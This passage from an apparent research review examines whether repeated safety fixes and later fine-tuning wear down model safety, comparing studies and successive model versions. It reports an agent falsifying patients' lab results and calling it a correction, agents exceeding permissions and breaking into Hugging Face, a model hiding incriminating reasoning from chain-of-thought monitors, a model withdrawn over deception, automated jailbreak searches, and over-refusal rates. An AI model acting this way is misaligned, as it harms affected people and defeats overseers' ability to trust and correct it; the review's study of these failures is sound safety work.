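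W_new = W_old + λ₁(v − W_old k)kᵀA⁻¹

In this formula, k and v are the key and value of the new fact. The term in brackets is the difference between the value the model should produce and the one it already produces. A is a running record of the keys the method has to protect, including those from earlier edits. The method therefore makes only the correction still needed, in a way that disturbs earlier edits as little as possible.

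With this method, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave the edited answer 98.8% of the time after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. However, it kept its original answers to only 11.3% of unrelated questions after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. Most of that damage had happened by 1,000 edits, so counting only successful edits would make the method look better than it is.

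Other studies put the limit for earlier methods at a few thousand edits. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), four of these methods erased almost all general language ability within about 4,000 edits, while the paper's own method lasted through all 20,877 edits in the test. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that most methods collapse beyond 5,000 edits but its own remains effective at 10,000. The limit also depends on the model. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) applied 15,000 edits to Llama 3 but stopped at 5,000 with Qwen2.5-7B because further edits made that model collapse.

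In *UltraEdit*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the most edits, 2 million to each of four models, and measured success rates of 81–83%. Their method keeps running averages of the signals it uses to compute each edit and rescales new signals to match, so that changes in the model do not distort later edits. When they stopped updating these averages in a smaller test, the success rate fell from 84% to 1%. They tested the models' general abilities only at 20,000 edits, so the effect of 2 million edits on those abilities is unknown.

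Many published success rates in this field are also too high. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that standard tests feed the model the correct answer word by word as it responds and cut off its output at the length of that answer, which hides any errors that follow. Under more realistic conditions, single edits to a Llama 2 model succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. After 1,000 sequential edits, the average success rate across six methods and three models was 9.3%. The best method, a form of fine-tuning, reached 40.5%.

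Yang and colleagues also tested directly whether new edits damage old ones. They edited 100 facts in five batches of 20 and retested every earlier batch after each new one. Success on the first batch started high but fell sharply as they added more batches, and later edits became less likely to work even when first made.

A poor final score can therefore have different causes. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, compared scores for the earliest quarter of edits with those for the latest quarter. With methods that retrain part of the model, recent edits scored much higher than early ones, a sign of forgetting. With WISE, a method that stores edits in an added memory, both scored poorly, which the paper attributes to interference among the accumulated edits.

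Keeping edits entirely outside the original weights protects the model's other behavior but can make the edits less reliable. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GRACE, one such method, left all unrelated answers intact after 1,000 edits, but only about 2% of its edits worked. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) applied successive edits to code-writing models. GRACE preserved most performance on unrelated tasks, while several methods that change the weights collapsed almost completely, and one model could only repeat the fragment "def". Filters and system prompt edits also leave the weights unchanged, so they should carry little risk of this kind of collapse.

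On the debt view, each edit does more damage than the last, but a model's collapse after thousands of edits does not by itself show this. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a simplified case in which each edit adds the same amount of distortion. Its measurements suggest that distortion can be worse in practice, because repeated editing also rearranges the internal structure that the calculation relies on.

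The counts are also hard to translate into safety fixes. A developer who released one weight change a week would take 38 years to make 2,000, but one safety fix may disturb the weights far more than one factual edit, because it usually changes how a model handles a broad class of requests.

### Repeated unlearning

Unlearning is closer to a safety fix than factual editing is, because it removes something unwanted, such as private data or dangerous knowledge. Developers may have to do it repeatedly as new requests arrive. *FIT to Forget* (2026) found that a single removal with a common method barely affected Llama-3-8B, but that after 25 successive requests the model was much worse at both forgetting what it should and retaining the rest. At one request a week, 25 requests would take about six months.

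*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) comes closest to showing that damage per fix can grow. It compared a series of knowledge removals on one model with the same removals on separate copies, with the amount of forgetting matched. The model that went through the whole series lost more general ability, and the extra loss grew as removals accumulated, which the paper calls cascading degradation. The paper proposes a remedy, but in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) that remedy failed to maintain both forgetting and general ability as requests accumulated. The later paper's own method restricts each update to directions that should not disturb earlier removals, and it preserved more general ability without weakening the forgetting.

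Protecting the rest of the model can also weaken the fixes. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) applied four removal requests in a row to a model trained on news articles. With a standard method, the model's score on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell by 37%. Adding a training term cut this loss to 3%, but the forgetting score fell by 28% over the four requests, whereas it rose with the standard method. The two methods had similar combined scores after the fourth request. Weakening the added term did not give a compromise, because retained knowledge then collapsed by the third request.

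### Training on all fixes together

A large developer can avoid a long series of changes by retraining a model on examples of every past fix at once. Liu and colleagues found that the same edits did much less harm when the editing method solved for all of them together, which supports this approach. The developer has to keep the examples, which is easier for safety fixes than for deletion requests, where keeping the data may defeat the purpose.

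However, joint training does not always protect each fix. Yang and colleagues found that one lookup-table method worked best when all its edits were made in a single batch, but the fine-tuning method worked best one edit at a time and became much worse with larger batches. They suggest that fine-tuning on a batch reduces the average error, which can come at the expense of individual edits. Retraining on a large pool of safety examples is more like this fine-tuning than like the lookup-table method.

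Arif and colleagues also got mixed results when they trained a single 100-token patch on toxicity and bias together. With this joint patch, the model's toxic rate was 1.6%, compared with 0% for two separate patches, and 12.4% of its sentences contained gendered words, compared with 5.6% for the separate patches applied in the better order. But the joint patch did better than the separate patches on a measure of the model's underlying preference for male or female pronouns.

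Joint training also cannot satisfy fixes that contradict each other. In the editing formula, two edits with the same key but different values produce a result between the two values. Factual edits rarely conflict in this way because most concern different subjects. Safety fixes often concern similar requests, such as a request for a short story about lethal doses and a mother's question about an overdose. The model has to learn to tell such requests apart, which depends on the training examples as much as on whether training is joint or sequential.

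Developers may be able to remove some of these conflicts without giving up a fix. Meng and colleagues identified neurons that affected the target risk and another risk in opposite ways, and froze the associated weights while training the defence. In five cases, freezing them offset between 35% and 196% of the increase in the other risk, and the defence still met its original target. An offset above 100% means the other risk ended up lower than before the defence.

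These experiments therefore support the interference claim well for small models that learn fixes one after another. For a large model retrained on all its fixes together, interference is probably weaker and depends more on how much the fixes overlap than on how many there are. That conclusion relies heavily on factual edits and on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and even the largest model that Gu and colleagues edited has 27 billion. None of the experiments applied a long series of safety fixes to a leading commercial model or tested the effect of repeatedly adding filters and lines to a system prompt.

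## Experiments on how later training weakens earlier safety training

Safety training can also weaken when a developer trains the model on something unrelated to safety. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can make a model answer harmful requests more often, even when all the examples are harmless. Other researchers have since repeatedly found the same effect. Researchers have not yet settled whether the loss keeps growing over repeated updates, or what it takes to prevent this.

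Most of the studies below give a model a fixed set of harmful requests, use a second model to judge the replies, and measure the share of requests the first model answers. This harmful-answer rate is a failure rate per test case.

### Treating safety as an old task

Continual learning researchers study how to teach a model a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) applied methods from this field by treating safety training as the first task and a customer's own training as the second. They started with a version of Llama-2-7B that had no safety training and trained it on 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that sounded harmful. They then trained the model on school mathematics, judging whether film reviews were positive, or programming.

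The table shows the harmful-answer rate after the second task for ordinary fine-tuning and six protective methods.

| Method | How it protects safety | Mathematics | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| MagMax | Merges the weight changes from both tasks afterwards | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% |
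| Learning without forgetting | Keeps the model's internal state on new examples close to the safe model's | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that would increase errors on stored safety examples | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Dark experience replay | Rehearses stored safety examples using the safe model's scores | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Refresh learning | Rehearses stored safety examples, with small unlearning steps in between | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

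The three most protective methods all keep some of the old safety examples. Two of them replay those examples during the new training. Dark experience replay also stores z, the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next word in its reply to a stored prompt x. Training then minimises

(error on the new task) + λ‖f(x) − z‖²

where f(x) is the current model's scores and λ sets how much the stored examples count. The second term grows as the model's behaviour on old safety prompts drifts from what it was.

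The stored examples amounted to only 5% of the new training data. Dark experience replay lowered the model's mathematics score from 24.8% to 22.0%, and the other replay method lowered its film-review score by 8 points. In a harder test, Alssum and colleagues made 10% of the customer's data harmful. After mathematics training with dark experience replay, the model gave harmful answers 2.3% of the time with 250 stored examples and 3.5% with 50, compared with 76.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it also refused 14% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

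Learning without forgetting needs no stored examples and caused only 3% of such refusals, but its harmful-answer rate rose to 56% when 20% of the data was harmful. For all three tasks, the paper lists the same rates for this method with clean data and with 10% harmful data, which may be a copying error.

### Finding the examples that do the damage

A developer may not have the old safety examples, for instance when adapting another company's model. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) therefore tried leaving out the new examples that do the most damage to safety. They looked at each example's gradient, which shows how training on it would change the model's weights, with a larger gradient meaning a larger change.

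The first experiment used three methods to choose 3,000 training examples from 15,000 harmless instructions. Qwen2.5-7B's harmful-answer rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, to 12.7% with random examples, and to 5.8% with examples near the median. The three methods ranked in the same order for Llama 3.1.

Their method applies this to each batch of training data:

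1. Compute the model's error on every example, and drop examples whose error is more than one standard deviation from the average. About 68% remain.
2. Compute the size of the gradient for each remaining example.
3. Train on the examples closest to the median gradient, keeping a number equal to 20% of the original batch.

Bach and colleagues then trained three models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The table gives harmful-answer rates averaged over the training stages.

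| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Examples near the median gradient | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Examples with the smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Random selection helped too, so part of the benefit probably comes from training on less data. Choosing the smallest gradients was safest but lowered task performance by 0.8–1.9 points compared with the median method. The median method increases the computing needed by 51%. Its average scores on the new tasks were about the same as or better than those from ordinary fine-tuning.

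Bach and colleagues suggest that large-gradient examples push a model back towards its behaviour before safety training. They found that models trained on these examples ended up closer to the original pretrained model than models trained on examples with median gradients. The large-gradient examples mostly had very short answers, averaging about 12 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 55 for the median group. Chat models tend to give long answers, so learning to give one-word answers requires a large change.

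This explanation doesn't fit every result. In the experiment by Alssum and colleagues, training on film-review labels did the least damage, even though those answers are about as short as possible. Perhaps a model that has learned to reply "positive" or "negative" also replies that way to harmful requests, which a judge would count as safe.

### Several rounds of training

The claim that later training wears down earlier safety training matters most if the losses add up over many updates. A study with only one later task cannot test this, and an average over several stages doesn't show how safety changed from one stage to the next. Two studies from 2026 retested safety after each round of training.

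Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on programming, German summaries and science questions, with 5,000 examples per task. They used all six possible task orders, and averaging across these orders separates the effect of each training round from the effect of the task. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, trained Llama-2-7B on medicine, law, programming, finance and science. Their safety score combines refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias.

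| Model and training | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | Harmful-answer rate | 52.1% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.7% | – | – |
| Llama 3, ordinary | Harmful-answer rate | 5.8% | 23.2% | 29.7% | 33.5% | – | – |
| Llama 2, ordinary | Safety score (higher is safer) | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| Llama 2, 10% safety examples in each round | Safety score (higher is safer) | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
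| Llama 2, SafeAnchor | Safety score (higher is safer) | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

On Llama 3, the first round added 17 points to the harmful-answer rate, the second 7 and the third 4. On Mistral, the rate fell slightly in the third round. On Llama 2, the loss per round grew from 13 points in the first round to 18 in the third, then shrank to 8 by the fifth. Guo and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the model having few refusals left. Unprotected training caused large cumulative losses in both studies, but the damage per update did not keep growing in either.

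The direction of Guo and colleagues' results is more trustworthy than their exact size. A starting score of 91.4 means the model scored at least 74% on truthfulness, even if it had perfect results on the other two parts. The newer models that Bach and colleagues fine-tuned scored between 38% and 50% on a test of the same name. Different scoring methods might explain the gap.

The order of tasks also made a large difference. Training on science questions raised Llama 3's harmful-answer rate only to 10.4% when they came first, but models that learned them last ended at 47.7% on average. Some later tasks partly reversed earlier losses in safety. In one order, training on programming in the third round lowered Mistral's rate from 72.9% to 57.9%. No order brought either model back to its starting rate. A developer therefore can't predict the damage from an update by testing it on a fresh model.

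It is less clear whether the number of rounds matters apart from the amount of training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also split 5,000 programming examples into three rounds. Llama 3's rate rose by 23 points, about the same as the 25 points from a single round with 5,000 examples. Mistral's rose by 17.5 points, compared with 7 from a single round. The two set-ups used different numbers of training steps, so the comparison is rough.

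Small differences between single runs can also mislead. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 fine-tuned versions of two models and found that safety measurements often changed substantially with the details of training and testing. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one order with three random seeds, and the final rates had a standard deviation of only 1.3 points on Mistral and 2.5 on Llama 3. The overall rise is much too large to be random variation between seeds.

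SafeAnchor, the method in the last row of the table, slows erosion in two ways. It uses 500 examples to estimate which directions of change in the weights affect safety, and removes most of the change in those directions from each update. After each round, it also tests the model on 200 harmful prompts and briefly retrains it if refusals have fallen by more than 5%. Nearly all the benefit came from changing the updates, since the score after three rounds was 83.7 without the testing and retraining and 85.2 with them.

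### The cost of replay

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also compared two ways of training on replayed examples. They added 500 stored examples to each task's 5,000: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. One version trained the model to give the stored answers. Another trained it only to match the original model's scores, as dark experience replay does, and a third did both. The table shows results after three tasks, averaged over three of the six orders. The harmless requests are difficult ones that resemble harmful requests.

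| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama 3: harmful requests answered | Llama 3: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Stored answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Original scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

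Replaying stored answers more than reversed the erosion of safety on both models, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Matching each model's original scores mostly kept the model as it was, including its faults. Mistral, for example, still answered nearly half of the harmful requests. Scores on the new tasks were similar with and without replay. Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless stored examples reduced Mistral's needless refusals by 11–15 points in two orders, but raised its harmful-answer rate by 1–6 points.

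In the row without replay, ordinary training made Llama 3 answer many more harmful requests, but it also cut refusals of difficult harmless ones from 72% to 11%. Some of what looks like lost safety is therefore a general shift towards answering, and part of that shift is an improvement for a model that refuses too much.

### Making refusals last longer

Guo and colleagues made safety examples 10% of the data in every round and still lost 40 points over five rounds. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used a slightly smaller share and ended with fewer harmful answers than they started with. The studies used different models and measures, which could explain the different results, but the content of the safety examples may matter too.

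Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that models forget stock refusals easily because the refusals have little to do with the request. Half of Llama-3-8B's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". In a training test, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as a fixed, unrelated sentence, which suggests it was learning a phrase rather than a reason to refuse.

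They then trained models on refusals that explained why a request was harmful. After further training on harmless data, these models gave harmful replies to 59–70% of requests in three set-ups, compared with 75–87% for models trained on fixed refusals. Much of that gap existed before the further training. In one set-up, the rate of harmful replies rose by 30 points with explained refusals and 26 with fixed ones. In the other two, it rose by 3 and 12 points less with explained refusals than with fixed ones. Explained refusals made the models safer overall, but the evidence that they reduce the harm done by further training is weaker.

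### Reinforcement learning and supervised training

All the erosion described so far came from supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce answers that someone else supplies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. On Llama-3.1-8B, supervised training lowered the average score on other tests by 28–39 points, depending on the task, while reinforcement learning lowered it by at most 3.4 points. These averages combine two safety tests with tests of mathematics and general knowledge, so they don't show the safety loss separately.

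Chen and colleagues traced the difference to where the training answers came from. With reinforcement learning, forgetting stayed low in most cases when they removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and also when they used a simpler algorithm. Supervised training forgot much less if the model wrote fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data, but answers written once by the starting model were not enough. *RL's Razor* (2025) offers the related explanation that forgetting depends on how far a model's replies on the new task move from the original ones, and that reinforcement learning reaches the same performance while moving them less. Chen and colleagues found that this link between movement and forgetting does not always hold.

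In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) directly measured safety after reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each answer. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3 points after reinforcement learning and rose by 25 points after supervised training.

Some erosion doesn't show in the average, partly because two of the models in the reinforcement-learning group started from a mathematics model that answered 63% of harmful requests in the largest test, and both improved. The 32-billion-parameter chat model answered 10% before reinforcement learning and 16% after. Two public models that other teams built from the same chat model with supervised training answered 28% and 50%. Those teams used different data, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that reinforcement learning weakens safety, though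 less than supervised training does.

Cho and colleagues also derived a condition under which safety should not change. In their simplified model, training multiplies the probability of each type of response by a factor that grows with its chance of success:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(g/β)

Here g is the chance that this type of response succeeds, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. If safe and unsafe responses are equally likely to succeed, the overall share of safe responses stays the same. Equal success rates are plausible for school mathematics, but less so for an agent that can finish a task faster by ignoring a restriction, where training would favour the unsafe response.

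### Whether the erosion reaches released models

A careful developer would add safety training at every round, but most of these experiments do not. A developer can also test the result before release and discard a bad version. Erosion in a laboratory model without these safeguards will therefore not necessarily appear in a product.

The replay results support this objection. With both kinds of replay, Mistral and Llama 3 finished with a lower harmful-answer rate than they started with in all six orders. Their final rates averaged 7.4% and 1.1%, compared with 68.7% and 33.5% without replay. Replay needs only a few hundred stored examples, so by this measure the weakening looks more like routine maintenance than a growing debt. The refusals of harmless requests are the larger problem, and a developer has to check for them separately.

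The protection was also less complete against deliberate attacks. Guo and colleagues used a computer search to find strings of characters that make a model more likely to comply, and added them to harmful requests. After three rounds with 10% safety examples, the model refused 49% of harmful requests under this attack, compared with 78% for SafeAnchor and 31% for ordinary training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested only fixed requests, so their replay results may look better than they would against attackers who adapt.

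Nearly all these models have 4–9 billion parameters, and none went through more than five rounds. Larger models are not necessarily more resistant. According to Bach and colleagues, Ji and colleagues had earlier found that larger models lose their safety training faster at first when trained against it.

The objection also applies only to training that the original developer controls. When a company downloads an open model and fine-tunes it for its own use, the developer has already finished its safety training. The company may not have the old safety examples or any reason to check whether fine-tuning has weakened that training.

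## Safety measurements across successive model versions

If updates gradually weaken safety in released products as they do in the laboratory, newer versions should do worse than older ones on the same tests. Five recent studies make that comparison for models from several companies. Newer models refuse openly harmful requests more often and write more secure code. Results are mixed when someone deliberately attacks the model, or when the model can reach a goal only by breaking a rule.

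### Harmful orders and deliberate attacks

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models in control of a simulated hospital robot. Each model received 270 harmful orders, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give a patient someone else's medication. Another model judged whether each response broke a principle of medical ethics, which counted as a failure. The average failure rate was 54%, and rates for individual models ranged from 6% to 98%.

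Models released later tended to fail less often. The rank correlation between release date and failure rate was −0.61, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means every newer model failed less often than every older one. The correlation was weaker among proprietary models alone (−0.40) and among models with downloadable weights (−0.46), so part of the overall trend may come from the mix of models at each date. Among the downloadable models, later releases still tended to fail less often after Nakao and Takemoto controlled for model size.

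The improvement was steady for GPT and Claude models but uneven for Gemini and Qwen. Some of the improvement came with more refusals of harmless orders. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 34% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 26%, more than the other Claude models. Safer models did not refuse harmless orders more often across all 72 models, but they did among the seven Claude models.

An instruction added to the prompt can have very different effects on different models. Nakao and Takemoto added two reminders to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 models with the highest failure rates. The average failure rate fell only from 90% to 85%, but one small medical model from Google went from refusing 7% of harmless orders to refusing 96%, which made it useless for controlling a robot. Developers therefore can't assume that an instruction carried over to a new model will still work as intended.

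Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models, against automated attacks. A search program started from 400 harmful requests and combined them with tactics such as role play and with disguises such as Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. For each combination of tactic, disguise and type of harm, it kept the attack that worked best on the model. An attack counted as successful if a judge model classified the reply as harmful and not a refusal.

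| Model | Parameters | Tailored attacks that succeeded | Original requests that succeeded | Cybercrime attacks that succeeded | Misinformation attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | 21% | 5% | 70% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 19% | 5% | 47% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 34% | 11% | 83% | 80% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 12% | 5% | 2% | 53% |

Gemma 3 was the easiest to attack, and Gemma 4 was the hardest. Mitra ran the search three times on each model, and every run on Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than every run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But three runs per model are too few to rule out chance. If two generations were equally easy to attack, all three runs on one would still have higher success rates than all three on the other 10% of the time.

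An earlier version of the paper put that probability at about 3% because of a programming error. It also counted every non-refusal as a successful attack, which made the rates two to three times as high. Mitra corrected both problems in November 2026, and the order of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 stayed the same. The judge is still a weak point, since a larger model agreed with only 74% of its harmful verdicts in a small check.

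Gemma 4 had the lowest overall rate of any Gemma model so far, but its recovery was incomplete. Its rate for misinformation was about three times that of Gemma 2, although it varied widely between runs. A developer who looked only at the overall score would miss this difference.

Mitra also replayed the attacks found on each generation against the other three, and only 1–8% of them succeeded. Most attacks are specific to the model on which the search found them. Later fixes by Google alone can't explain the low success rates, because attacks found on newer models also mostly failed on older ones. Replaying old attacks can therefore understate how vulnerable a model is. Attacks from other generations succeeded against Gemma 3 about 5–7% of the time, while a fresh search reached 34%.

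Prompts written by human attackers also produced mixed results. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four models, and later their successors, on 726 prompts from 26 professional testers. Half of the prompts included an image. Human raters graded how harmful each reply was.

| Older model → newer model | All attacks that succeeded | Attacks with images | Text-only attacks |
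|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o only because of the prompts with images. On text alone it did slightly better. The size of the change is uncertain, because GPT-4o's rates are lower in the paper's main text than in its full table.

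The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often. Their higher rates may partly reflect a general shift towards answering, like the one that ordinary training caused in Llama 3. Ford and colleagues used only adversarial prompts, so their results don't show whether the newer models also became more helpful with harmless ones.

The two rounds also had different raters, 17 in the first and 12 in the second. A stricter second group could have made GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look worse than they were. But stricter raters would presumably also have raised the rates for Pixtral and Qwen, and both fell, so this is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

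### Pressure to break rules, and insecure code

An agent can also do harm that nobody asked for. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which a model can meet a performance target only by breaking a rule. In one, the model has to invite 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial. Only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify, but the model can edit their records. A model from the Chinese company MiniMax overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and described this as a data correction.

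Each scenario has one version that orders the model to meet the target and another that only makes clear how much depends on meeting it. Four judge models score each run from 0 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counts as an intentional violation. Li and colleagues later extended the study to models from 2026 and compared nine of them with their predecessors.

| Older version → newer version | Runs with a violation | Change in percentage points | Average severity (0–5) |
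|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% → 62.8% | +22.8 | 1.56 → 2.56 |
| GPT-5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% → 21.2% | +14.9 | 0.39 → 0.71 |
| Qwen 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2% → 43.8% | +4.5 | 1.76 → 1.67 |
| Kimi K2 0905 → 2.6 | 32.5% → 33.8% | +1.2 | 1.47 → 1.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% → 0.0% | −1.3 | 0.07 → 0.01 |
| GLM 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% → 25.0% | −5.4 | 1.96 → 0.92 |
| MiniMax M2 → M2.7 | 42.5% → 35.9% | −6.6 | 1.68 → 1.37 |
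| Qwen 3-Max → 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% → 28.8% | −6.7 | 1.49 → 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro → 3.1 Pro | 55.6% → 43.8% | −11.8 | 2.35 → 1.82 |

The violation rate rose in four model families and fell in five. The average across all nine rose only slightly, from 31% to 33%. With about 80 runs per model, only the rises for Grok and GPT are too large to attribute to sampling noise. Average severity, however, fell in seven of the nine families, and the falls for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini are also too large to attribute to noise.

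The results also depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. The tested models broke the rules in 67% of runs when preparing a journal submission but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant application, although both tasks involved nearly the same steps. Some old and new versions might therefore rank differently on another set of 40 scenarios.

The benchmark shows that a newer model is not always safer, even from a leading developer. A company that replaced GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.5 would have got an agent that broke rules more than three times as often in these scenarios.

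Insecure code is a quieter kind of failure, because the program works and the user may not notice the problem. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer*, tested 32 models from seven families, with three successive versions in each. Every model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks. One automatic test checked whether a program did its job, and another attacked it. The main measure was

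security gap = share of programs that work − share that work and withstand the attack

In every family, the newest version wrote more programs that passed both tests than the oldest did, but no family closed the gap. Among the newest flagship models, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest gap, at 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues concluded from three families that models were getting smarter but not safer. The larger study gives that conclusion weaker support.

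Google's models improved on one measure of security but not clearly on another. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, while the share that worked but were insecure fell by only 3 points, too little to distinguish from no change. Among working programs, however, the insecure share fell from about 44% to 30%. A developer who always gets working code from either model would therefore run into fewer security holes with the newer one.

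Some weaknesses also got worse even as the totals improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never wrote programs that run a user's text as code, but the flaw returned in Gemini 3.1 Pro. In these tests, GPT-4o never wrote a program that read past the end of a block of memory, but OpenAI's newest models did. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model than Sol, wrote less secure code than GPT-5 mini in most of the 16 weakest categories.

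Santos de Moura and colleagues traced one regression to its cause by reading the programs the models wrote. In a text-search task, programs from earlier models searched for the exact words the user typed. Programs from the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated those words as a regular expression, which describes a pattern of text to match. An attacker can write a pattern that takes so long to process that the program stalls.

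The models switched to a more powerful method that needed a protection the old one didn't. This doesn't look like one fix undoing another, or like safety training wearing away. In the backlog equation, it would count as new work coming due.

### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.1

Comparisons of two or three versions skip the releases in between. OpenAI's models from July to September 2026 can be compared more closely because the company described what had changed in each one. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which also chose the tests.

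GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had safeguards against cyberattacks that blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. In tests of coding agents, however, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user had intended, although it rarely did so.

The next release, GPT-6 Astra, did much better on this point. OpenAI based a test on a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model difficult or impossible tasks and checks whether it exceeds its permissions. At Astra's launch in September, OpenAI reported that without the safeguards used in products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permissions in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

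The improvement was smaller on more ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Some of the remaining flags may be false alarms. Still, Astra succeeded completely on a test modelled on a known failure but only partly in this simulation, which suggests that some of the gain was specific to that kind of failure.

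Astra also improved on tests unrelated to the incident. The success rate of attacks that redirect an agent through harmful instructions hidden in web pages or documents fell from 3.8% to 0.2%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones, whereas some of the Claude models in the hospital test improved on one of these measures at the expense of the other.

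OpenAI's monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. This safeguard was weaker for Astra than for Sol, because Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI nevertheless found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. A failure rate alone would show that improvement but not that Astra was harder to monitor.

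OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company expected the model to be much better at working without human help but cancelled the release. The model did not meet safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), which cited the *New York Times* on the reason for the cancellation.

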